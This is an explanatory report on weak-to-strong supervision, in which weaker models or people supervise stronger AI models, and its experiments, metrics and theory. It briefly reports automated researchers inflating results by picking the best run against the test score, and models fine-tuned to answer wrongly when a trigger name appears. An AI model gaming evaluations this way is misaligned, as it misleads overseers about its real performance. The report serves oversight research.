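# Four ways to supervise a strong AI model with a weaker one: debate, easy-to-hard training, small-model search and routing among specialised teachers

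## What weak-to-strong supervision is and where each approach intervenes

Weak-to-strong supervision is the attempt to get full use out of a capable AI model when the only available supervisor, a person or a smaller model, is less capable. Developers steer language models by having people compare or rate their answers, then training the models to make the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that gave the subject its present form, describes a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human raters could not reliably judge whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, even though the training depends on their ratings.

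Remedies are hard to test on the real case because nobody can score an experiment whose answers can't be checked. Burns and colleagues therefore studied a substitute, in which a small model (the weak teacher) stands in for the person and a larger pretrained model (the strong student) stands in for the AI system that is more capable than its supervisors. The researchers choose tasks with known answers, train the student on the teacher's answers, and score it against the known ones. The experiments work with any such pair of models and need no human raters, so they are quick and cheap to repeat.

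The capability gap is the difference in ability between teacher and student. The strong ceiling is the student model's score when it is trained on correct answers instead. Researchers usually report how much of the distance between the teacher's score and this ceiling the student covers. In the 2023 experiments, students nearly always outscored their teachers but usually stopped well short of the ceiling. A small model is only an analogy for a human supervisor, and its errors may differ in kind from those people would make.

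### Labels, log-probabilities and reward models

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a much shorter second stage that trains the model on examples of a particular task. Each example has a label, which is the answer the model is trained to give. In many weak-to-strong experiments, the model receives a question with a proposed answer, and the label is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A weak label is the weak teacher's output, used in place of the known answer. It is often a probability, such as 0.7, which preserves some of the teacher's uncertainty.

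A model assigns a probability to each possible label or next token, and researchers measure its predictions by the logarithms of these probabilities. A log-probability is zero when the model is certain of an outcome and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Fine-tuning reduces the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the label. Using natural logarithms, a model that gives the right label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, so it is largest when the model is confidently wrong. Adding the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a passage measures how likely the model would be to write that passage.

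A reward model, or evaluator, scores answers instead of writing them. Developers usually train one on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that people preferred. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. In the weak-to-strong version, the weak teacher supplies the preferences. Developers then train other models to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so its errors spread to those models.

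### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Burns and colleagues hope that a student can outperform the model whose answers it trains on because of what it already learned in pretraining. They argue that a model that can generate complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor doesn't have to teach the ability, only to show which task is meant, and mostly correct labels might be enough for that. Researchers call this eliciting an ability.

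The difference matters a great deal. A teacher that gets hard physics questions wrong can't teach the physics needed to answer them, so if the student lacks that knowledge too, cleverer training won't produce it.

Unfortunately the two cases are hard to tell apart from outside. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a model with a dormant ability and a model with no ability can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data. They propose to measure how much usable information the model absorbs from the labels. Take the model's loss on each training label just before the model trains on it, add these losses up, and subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of fresh examples:

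EDL = (sum of the losses on the n training labels, each taken before the update) − n × (average test loss of the finished model)

To illustrate this excess description length (EDL), suppose a model is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It starts at even odds, a loss of one bit per question, and ends with a loss of 0.1 bits per question. If the loss drops to its final level after five examples, the EDL is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. If the loss falls evenly across all 1,000, the EDL is about 450 bits. The model ends up equally good either way, but in the slow case it needs a hundred times as much information from the labels.

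*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, sometimes only a few bits in a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

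This is good evidence that abilities can lie dormant and that very little training can bring them out. It is less reassuring for weak supervision, because a little information can also bring out the wrong behaviour. A weak teacher's labels are mostly correct, but they are always the answers the small model would give, and a student that learns to predict the small model gains nothing over it. A fast early improvement may also be trivial, because Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the required answer format produces a burst of improvement at the start of training.

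Fine-tuning isn't always elicitation, either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that sufficiently good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. A student's improvement therefore doesn't prove that it already had the ability. Burns and colleagues also concede that their own tests may overstate the case for elicitation. Simple science questions like the ones they used very probably appear in the pretraining text in some form, whereas a superhuman ability might never have appeared in any text.

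### Where the four approaches act

Researchers can respond to a weak supervisor by trying to strengthen the supervision or by trying to make the student generalize correctly from imperfect supervision, a distinction Ansh draws in the forum post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*. The first is called scalable oversight and includes debate. Papers relate these terms differently. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) treats scalable oversight as part of weak-to-strong generalization, while Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat the two as complementary. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ask how to recover the performance the student would have had with correct labels, and they accept methods whether or not they use generalization. That framing is broad enough to cover all four approaches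 in this report.

A question from SciQ, a collection of science questions that several of these studies use, illustrates how the approaches differ. It asks what people use to lift scrap iron, rolls of steel and car parts. The proposed answer, electromagnets, is correct. Most adults would find this easy, but this example assumes that the weak teacher cannot tell whether the answer is correct, so that the question can represent one that is hard for its supervisor.

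Debate intervenes at the judgement stage, before any label exists. Two copies of a strong model argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge, whose verdict can then become the label. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), the weak teacher is the judge. Lang and colleagues print a debate on the electromagnet question. One copy explains that a current through a coil around an iron core creates a magnetic field, which attracts the load. The other objects that such a field can hold metal but is too weak to lift large masses. The method relies on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. Here, though, the reply to the objection mostly repeats that electromagnets do lift things, which would give a judge who knew no physics little basis for a decision.

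Easy-to-hard training changes which questions get labels. People label only questions they can answer reliably, perhaps whether a magnet attracts an iron nail, and the developer counts on the training carrying over to harder, unlabelled ones such as the electromagnet question. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on an evaluator trained on easy competition mathematics problems. The evaluator then scores candidate solutions to hard problems, on the reasoning that checking an answer is easier than producing it. In the scrapyard example, it would rank "electromagnets" against rival answers even though nobody had ever marked an answer to that question.

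Small-model search guides the large model while it generates text, without changing its parameters. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses two versions of a small model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Asked how a scrapyard lifts steel, for example, the large model produces several possible next stretches of text. Each stretch's score is its log-probability under the tuned small model minus its log-probability under the untuned one, so a stretch that is twice as likely under the tuned version scores log 2, about 0.69. The search keeps the best-scoring stretches, and the large model continues from them. The subtraction isolates what fine-tuning changed in the small model, such as a preference for helpful answers, so the large model still has to supply the physics. The paper tests the method on sentiment, summaries and instruction-following, where a small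 model's preferences are more likely to be useful than its knowledge.

Teacher assignment determines which teacher's label the item receives. In a pool of small models each trained on one school subject, for example, only the physics model might be good at questions about electromagnets, and the other models would outweigh it in a vote or an average. A correct label would show which specialist to trust, but none is available. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, use the student's answers to choose instead. They first train the student under a generalist teacher, then take the label from the specialist whose output is closest to the student's current answer. They tested this on images, not written questions.

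Liu and Alahi describe their method as a hierarchical mixture of experts. The experts in teacher assignment are separate, finished models that get no further training and only label examples for the student. The name can mislead because, in large language models, "mixture of experts" normally refers to layers inside one network, where a router sends each piece of the input to a few of many sub-networks and is trained together with them.

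What counts as weak differs between the approaches. Debate is meant for labels that are poor because an unaided judge makes mistakes. Easy-to-hard training assumes good labels that cover only the easier tasks. In small-model search the guiding model is weak, and in routing among specialised teachers each teacher is too narrow. An approach may therefore not address the weakness in a given case. Specialists don't help with a question that none of them can answer, and easy-to-hard training cannot begin unless somebody can label the easy questions correctly. The approaches also rely on elicitation to different degrees. Liu and Alahi allow that a specialist may get an answer right where the student can only guess the subject area, so the specialist's label teaches the student something it didn't know.

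The approaches act at different points, so developers can combine them. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2023 OpenAI paper, suggests in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that people could judge a set of debates and a strong model could then learn to extend those judgements to new debates. He acknowledges that once a model works on questions nobody can evaluate, its developers are taking a "leap of faith on generalization", and he expects a superhuman model to understand when they are taking it.

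## Setting up the experiment and reading the score

A weak-to-strong experiment takes three training runs and a set of questions with known answers. Burns and colleagues first split each dataset in half. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak teacher, on the correct labels in the first half and used its answers to the second half as weak labels. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to measure the strong ceiling. They evaluated all three models on the same test.

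The teacher has to label questions it has not trained on. Otherwise it could repeat memorized answers, and its labels would overstate its ability. Burns and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no items, so the scrap iron question from SciQ might become one item with electromagnets as the proposed answer and another with a wrong answer. A teacher that had trained on one of these items would have a good idea of the answer to the other, so they kept such items in the same half.

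On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the model's last layer with a small classifier that gives a probability for each of the two labels, and they trained the model for two passes through the data. The test sets contained equal numbers of each label, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers decided when to stop training the student by measuring its agreement with the weak labels on a separate validation set, since in the real situation nobody would have correct labels to check against. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, used four separate sets of questions for this reason. Two had correct labels, for training the teacher and for the final test, and two had weak labels, for training the student and for deciding when to stop.

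### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of how far the student gets from teacher to ceiling is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with correct labels.

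Dividing by the gap lets researchers compare tasks with different amounts of room for improvement. A six-point gain is excellent if only eight points were available and poor if forty were. But the ceiling is only what one model scored after one kind of training. If the ceiling on a set of medical questions is 65%, a student with a perfect PGR still gets 35% of them wrong.

### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. They give each model's size as a fraction of GPT-4's training compute. The largest model took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. Their "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

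The most encouraging results came from 22 language datasets covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects. Even with very weak teachers, students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. For a given teacher, PGR rose with the size of the student, which is promising because the method is meant for students far more capable than their supervisors.

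The chess results were the opposite. In each Lichess puzzle, the models read the moves of a game and had to produce the best next move. Burns and colleagues trained the teacher on 50,000 puzzles, had it label another 50,000 for the student, and tested on 5,000. PGR was above 40% for some pairs of similar size but close to zero with the smallest teachers, and for a given teacher it fell as the student grew.

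On the third task, the models had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. Accuracies on this task all lie between about 60% and 72%, so the gap is at most about 12 points, and a tenth of it is roughly one point. This is the most worrying of the three results because reward models perform this task in the training of ChatGPT and similar systems. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

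### The auxiliary confidence loss

Plain training pushes the student towards the teacher's label even where the label is wrong and the student already has the right answer. Burns and colleagues' best-known remedy, the auxiliary confidence loss, gives the student's own answer some weight:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1)

CE stands for cross-entropy, which is the loss from the previous section extended to labels that are probabilities, and α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The formula is equivalent to training on a single blended label:

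blended label = (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded student answer

Suppose the correct label is 1, the teacher gives it a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training would pull the student down towards 0.4. With α at 0.75, the student's 0.8 rounds to 1 and the blended label is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so training moves the student slightly closer to the right answer. The same calculation also reinforces the student's confident mistakes, so the method helps only if the student is right more often than the teacher when they disagree.

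Burns and colleagues therefore increased α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch rounded to 1, because they knew half the labels should be 1. This balancing usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few cases. It is practical only for tasks with a handful of possible labels, so it can't be applied directly to open-ended writing.

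With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Burns and colleagues say the resulting model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, although its teacher was only at GPT-2's level. The gain may be about 30 points instead of 55, because the paper's introduction gives "about half" as the typical PGR for GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level teacher without the confidence loss.

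The method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. It also didn't help on some datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. According to the same summary, it "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

Later tests on smaller models found much smaller gains. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to teach Llama 3 8B (eight billion). The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight gain for GPT-2 series models on preferences about harmless answers. Both results are consistent with the 2023 paper. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's scale and found that the confidence loss had made little difference there in 2023 either.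 But the 2023 paper's most impressive number comes from a very wide gap between proprietary models, and these tests of smaller open models don't reproduce it.

### Intermediate models and extra fine-tuning

Chess students did well under teachers close to their own size, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a wide size gap in several steps, which they call bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles to train a somewhat larger one, which labels new puzzles for a larger one still. They trained two intermediate models before the final student, using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as the gap widened, instead of levelling off as it had under plain training.

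Bootstrapping improved results in chess, but in preliminary experiments it helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is because wide gaps between teacher and student were not lowering PGR on those tasks. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes a similar attempt, in which a weak teacher taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then taught GPT-4o mini. The intermediate step partly prevented a loss of accuracy, but GPT-4o mini still picked up too many of the weak teacher's faults.

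For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues tried an extra round of fine-tuning before the student saw any weak labels. The student learned to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the answers people had ranked worst, without being told which answers people preferred. The researchers aimed to make the features that separate good answers from bad ones more prominent, so that weak labels could bring them out more easily. This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

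The extra step also helps a model trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues gave it to the ceiling model too. Otherwise, the PGR could be too high. Suppose a teacher scores 60%, an improved student 66% and the old ceiling 70%. The PGR is 0.6, but if the same extra step raises the ceiling to 72%, the PGR falls to 0.5. Burns and colleagues also acknowledge a possible leak, since people or stronger models had written some of the answers in those conversations, and the student could learn from them what good answers look like.

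Most of the other methods they tried didn't reliably help. Stronger regularization, which discourages large changes to the model, brought no significant improvement, and neither did training the student to give the same answer to rephrased questions. Keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. EleutherAI tried having the trained student relabel its own training data for a fresh copy of itself, which didn't consistently help. Burns and colleagues describe the successful methods as proofs of concept and do not recommend deploying them.

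### When PGR misleads

PGR becomes unreliable when the teacher and the ceiling have nearly the same score. Suppose the teacher scores 87% and the ceiling 90%. A student at 88% has a PGR of 0.33 and a student at 89% has 0.67, so a one-point gain in score doubles the PGR.

That one-point difference may be sampling error. A test is a sample of all the questions that researchers could have asked, so an accuracy p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about one point for 88% on 1,000 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same calculation for a well-known coding test of 164 problems, where the standard error at 50% accuracy is 4 points. An error of one point in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.33 when the gap is three points, but by only 0.05 when the gap is twenty points. The other two scores also contain errors, and if the teacher's true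 score were 88%, the first student would have recovered none of the gap.

Researchers can reduce this error by comparing models question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. If two students score 88% and 89% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. If they instead answer the same 1,000 questions, and the better student alone is right on 30 while the other alone is right on 20, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Even then, a one-point lead is weak evidence that one student is better. The usual formulas also assume that the questions are independent, which isn't true when several test items come from one multiple-choice question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives clustered standard errors for this case.

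Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, show how bad the problem can get. They fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and tested whether simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could still recover the truth. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks true items above false ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On one dataset, the scores that set the bottom and top of the PGR scale both rounded to 0.64, and the PGRs for different methods ranged from below −20 to 5.38.

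To avoid this, they average the raw scores across datasets before calculating the ratio. The method with a PGR of −14.59 on that dataset had a PGR of 0.54 across all of them. Averaging the ratios would have let one meaningless number dominate the result. EleutherAI dealt with a similar problem by leaving out four datasets on which the teacher, student and ceiling all had an almost perfect AUROC. Narrow gaps also matter for Lang and colleagues' debate results.

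Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are possible, and they need different explanations:

| Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 68 | 80 | −0.2 | The student is worse than its teacher |
| 70 | 82 | 80 | 1.2 | The student beats the model trained on correct labels |
| 80 | 78 | 79 | 2.0 | The student is the worst of the three |

A negative PGR can reflect a real failure. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports negative values when the teacher's training data differed from the data it later had to label. A PGR above 1 often means that something is wrong with the ceiling. The ceiling run may have used poor settings or too few labels, or the student may have had an extra training step that the ceiling model did not. In the last row of the table, the ceiling is below the teacher, so the numerator and denominator are both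 negative, and a student that did worse than its teacher appears to have recovered twice the gap.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a study of weakly supervised reward models, reports PGRs of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%, each calculated from accuracies averaged over three runs. A gain of 1.23 points over a gap of 0.08 points would produce the first. The paper also gives the student's gain over the teacher in percentage points, which is much easier to interpret.

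### Designing a test that can be trusted

The simplest protection is to choose a suitable pair of models. The teacher should score clearly above chance, because labels from a teacher that is guessing contain no information about the task. The gap between its score and the ceiling should be wide enough that an error of a point or two hardly changes the PGR. Wen and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to teach Qwen3-4B-Base for these two reasons, and because each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, which makes experiments easier to repeat.

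Chance affects training too, because the random seed determines such things as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can get different scores, so researchers should train with several seeds and report the average and the spread. Picking the best run afterwards lets chance inflate the result. Wen and colleagues caught their automated researchers doing this when given unlimited access to the test score.

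The three accuracies should appear beside every PGR, so that readers can see how wide the gap was. The strong model's zero-shot score, which is its accuracy with a simple prompt and no training, is just as useful, but PGR leaves it out. For example, a teacher at 60%, a student at 72% and a ceiling at 80% give a PGR of 0.6. If the strong model already scored 75% zero-shot, training on the weak labels made it worse.

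In the 2023 chess experiments, the models had read many chess games in pretraining, and some students trained by much weaker teachers did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. On a sample of the language datasets, prompting the largest students with five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels or better, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting. Wen and colleagues include a zero-shot baseline with a carefully optimized prompt.

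An experimenter who trains the teacher on a few correct labels could instead train the strong model on them directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes the outperforming ratio to compare these options. It is the error of the strong model trained directly on those labels divided by the error of the weak-to-strong student, where both errors exclude the part no model could avoid. If the ratio is below 1, training the strong model directly gives the lower error.

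The hardest rule to keep is not to tune the method against correct labels. Burns and colleagues measured how much breaking it raises the score. Under plain training, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's mistakes, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. On the language datasets, stopping at the best point according to the correct labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to the weak labels. On reward modelling, it added about 5 points. Combined with generative fine-tuning, it brought the reward-modelling PGR to 30–40%, but a developer without the correct labels could not get that result.

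Researchers can cheat in this way without meaning to, by trying many versions of a method and keeping whichever scores best on the test. Burns and colleagues admit that they checked results against correct labels many times while developing their methods. To reduce this risk, they tuned their settings only on smaller models and eight of the language datasets, and kept GPT-4 and about half of the datasets for later. This compromise is sensible, but it protects the language results better than the other two sets of results, where the task was the same throughout.

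### Two ways the experiment may be too easy

Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiment differs from supervising superhuman models, and both could make their results look too good.

First, future models may find it easier to copy their supervisors. Pretraining on human writing makes a language model very good at predicting what people will say. Training it on flawed human labels could then teach it to predict the labels a person would give, including the errors, instead of giving better answers of its own. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting what small language models would say, and the larger students reproduced their teachers' mistakes less often than the smaller ones did.

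To see how much this matters, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding to every question a sentence that gave the teacher's verdict and asked the student what it thought. PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 under plain training, and from around 0.8 to an average of 0.046 with the confidence loss, although a few tasks still showed a worthwhile gain. The test is extreme, since no real model would be given its supervisor's answer. But it shows that the main results depend on the teacher's errors being hard to predict, and nobody knows whether human errors will be hard for a superhuman model to predict. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy by having children of about eight or nine label data for today's strongest models.

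The second difference is that the students may have seen the answers in pretraining, whereas superhuman knowledge may not be written down anywhere. Burns and colleagues address this with an experiment on images. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students used DINO, a family of vision models that learn from pictures without any labels. The DINO models were left unchanged, and only a simple classifier on top was trained on AlexNet's labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%, and the larger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. The larger student has the better accuracy but the worse PGR, which is another reason to report both. The conference version of the paper presents this experiment as evidence that weak labels can bring out abilities a model never saw demonstrated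 in pretraining.

This fairly answers the narrow version of the objection, because the DINO models had never seen a correct label for any picture. It doesn't show that the same would happen with knowledge beyond human reach, since people easily recognize objects in photographs. EleutherAI concludes from its own replication that even if a student happens to generalize as its developers want, they can only confirm it with a source of correct answers more reliable than the weak supervision.

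## Why a strong student can beat its teacher, and when it copies the errors

A student trained only on a weaker teacher's answers often doesn't copy the teacher's mistakes, even though a large model could easily memorize every weak label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains why. (Hunter Lang is not the Lang who co-wrote the debate paper.) It distinguishes two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student gives the right answer where the teacher's label was wrong. In coverage expansion, the student answers questions that the teacher left unlabelled.

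### Correcting wrong labels and filling in missing ones

The main example uses a very crude teacher, which labels film reviews by counting two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and leaves it unlabelled if the counts are equal. The rule makes predictable mistakes, such as giving a positive label to a review that says "it is incredible that anyone financed this dull film".

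Suppose ten reviews all complain about a dull plot. Nine use the word "horrible" and one uses "incredible", so the teacher labels nine negative and one positive. A student whose pretraining lets it recognise that all ten say much the same thing will tend to give them the same label. Training favours "negative" because that conflicts with only one of the teacher's labels, while "positive" conflicts with nine. The student therefore gets all ten right, while the teacher got nine.

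An eleventh review calls the plot dull but contains neither word. The teacher gives it no label, so the student never trains on it. The student still answers "negative" because the review resembles the other ten.

Both effects depend on the student giving similar items the same answer, which Hunter Lang and colleagues call robustness. They also depend on the data. Mislabelled and unlabelled items need enough correctly labelled neighbours, where a review's neighbours might be its paraphrases. The paper calls this property expansion and measures it with a constant, c, which is larger when the correctly labelled items connect to more of the mislabelled ones. For a perfectly robust student, the bound on items that the teacher labelled is:

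student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the teacher's error rate, and the bound is calculated separately for each true label. When c is zero, the bound is simply the worst case, in which every disagreement with the teacher adds to the teacher's errors. A large c can bring the bound below α, which guarantees that the student beats its teacher.

Hunter Lang and colleagues tested this on reviews from the film site IMDb. The student was a simple linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers. To estimate c, they paraphrased mislabelled reviews so that neither of the two words appeared, then had GPT-4 reword one sentence to add the word matching the true sentiment. This gave each mislabelled review a correctly labelled neighbour. The student's figures below are the worst of five training runs,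 and the bound is a slightly tighter version of the formula above.

| True sentiment | Teacher's error | c | Bound | Student's error | Student's error on unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones. The bound separated the two cases correctly. On unlabelled reviews of both kinds, the student did much better than guessing. These results come from only one dataset and one rule, and c is an estimate because computing its exact value is intractable.

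Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) build on this theory in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They trace the correction to "overlap points", items that contain both a pattern the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can use. In the film example, a review might contain "horrible" and also describe wooden acting. The teacher uses the word to label the review correctly, and the student can learn from that label that wooden acting is a bad sign.

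### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on the student's advantage. They study models that predict a quantity, such as how soluble a molecule is, and they measure error by the average squared difference. The misfit is the average squared difference between the teacher's predictions and those of the trained student. Their theorem says:

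student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student's predictions still differ from the teacher's by 0.05 after training, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The theorem assumes that the student's pretrained representation stays fixed and that training chooses only a function on top of it. The available functions must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available, as with a linear last layer. The correct function must be one of them (realizability). Training must also find the closest possible fit to the teacher over all inputs, not just over a sample.

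In the proof, each possible set of predictions is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The functions available to the student form a convex region that contains the truth but usually not the teacher. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest to the teacher. At that point, the angle between the line to the teacher and the line to the truth must be at least 90 degrees. Otherwise a small step towards the truth, which convexity allows, would bring the student closer to the teacher. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth. Rearranging this gives the bound.

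An example with two molecules, both with a true value of 1, shows where the improvement comes from. The teacher predicts 1.0 and 0.4, so its mean squared error is (0 + 0.36)/2 = 0.18. The student's representation treats the molecules as identical, so it must predict the same value for both, and the closest fit to the teacher's predictions is their average, 0.7. The student's misfit to the teacher is then 0.09, and its error is 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. The student does better because it can't reproduce the teacher's mistaken difference between the two molecules. The same explanation applies to the ten film reviews.

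In experiments on artificial data and three sets of molecules, the student's gain was close to its misfit. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples and for a truth slightly outside the student's reach, but it adds error terms that can be large. Subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error should therefore give roughly the student's error, but for one teacher on the solubility data it gave −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error. The student's actual error was 1.39. Still, choosing the teacher with the lowest estimate produced the best student on two of the three datasets. The method requires correct labels to measure the teacher's true error.

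### Other losses, and why disagreement can be bad

Language-model classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it underlies cross-entropy. They also weakened the convexity assumption for classification by letting the student be a weighted average of k strong models, which adds an error term to the bound that vanishes as k grows. Real experiments train one student, so the theory still doesn't quite describe them.

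*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a misfit bound for KL divergence under the original convexity and realizability assumptions. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the main result applies when the student minimizes the reverse form. Ordinary cross-entropy training corresponds to the forward form, which requires one more assumption.

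The theorems tie a student's gain to misfit, which is the disagreement that remains once the student has matched the teacher as closely as it can. Realizability guarantees that this remaining disagreement brings the student closer to the truth. Disagreement in general carries no such guarantee, since a student that answers at random also disagrees with its teacher a great deal. Charikar and colleagues show what happens when the assumptions fail. When they had a large network teach a small one, the labels were nearly correct, and the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. In another experiment, they gave both networks much less pretraining data. The larger network, this time the student, learned the worse representation, so its disagreement with the smaller one was again a loss.

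If a teacher answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and the student disagrees with it on 10% of them, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how many of the disagreements fall on the teacher's mistakes.

Yao and colleagues also give limits for classification that need neither convexity nor realizability. If D is the KL divergence between teacher and student, and C is a constant, then:

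teacher's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√D

The upper limit allows the student to be worse than its teacher. Under the lower limit, the student can do much better than the teacher only if D stays large, which is awkward because the method trains the student to make D small. The paper doesn't give a practical value for C, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how much improvement to expect.

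A similar bound applies to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. Calibration error is measured on a scale from 0 to 2, and the student's must be within 2√(1 − e^(−D)) of the teacher's. A D of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.20 in either direction, and a D of 0.1 allows 0.62, which rules out very little. The bound is therefore useful mainly for students that imitate the teacher closely, which will be badly calibrated if the teacher is.

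The accompanying experiments used GPT-2 models, the Pythia family of open language models, and a dataset of preferences about harmless answers. Better teachers produced more accurate students. Larger students tended to be less well calibrated, and a given student was best calibrated when its teacher was of intermediate size.

### What pretraining contributes

All of these explanations assume that the student already has a useful representation of the data. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined when pretraining supplies one.

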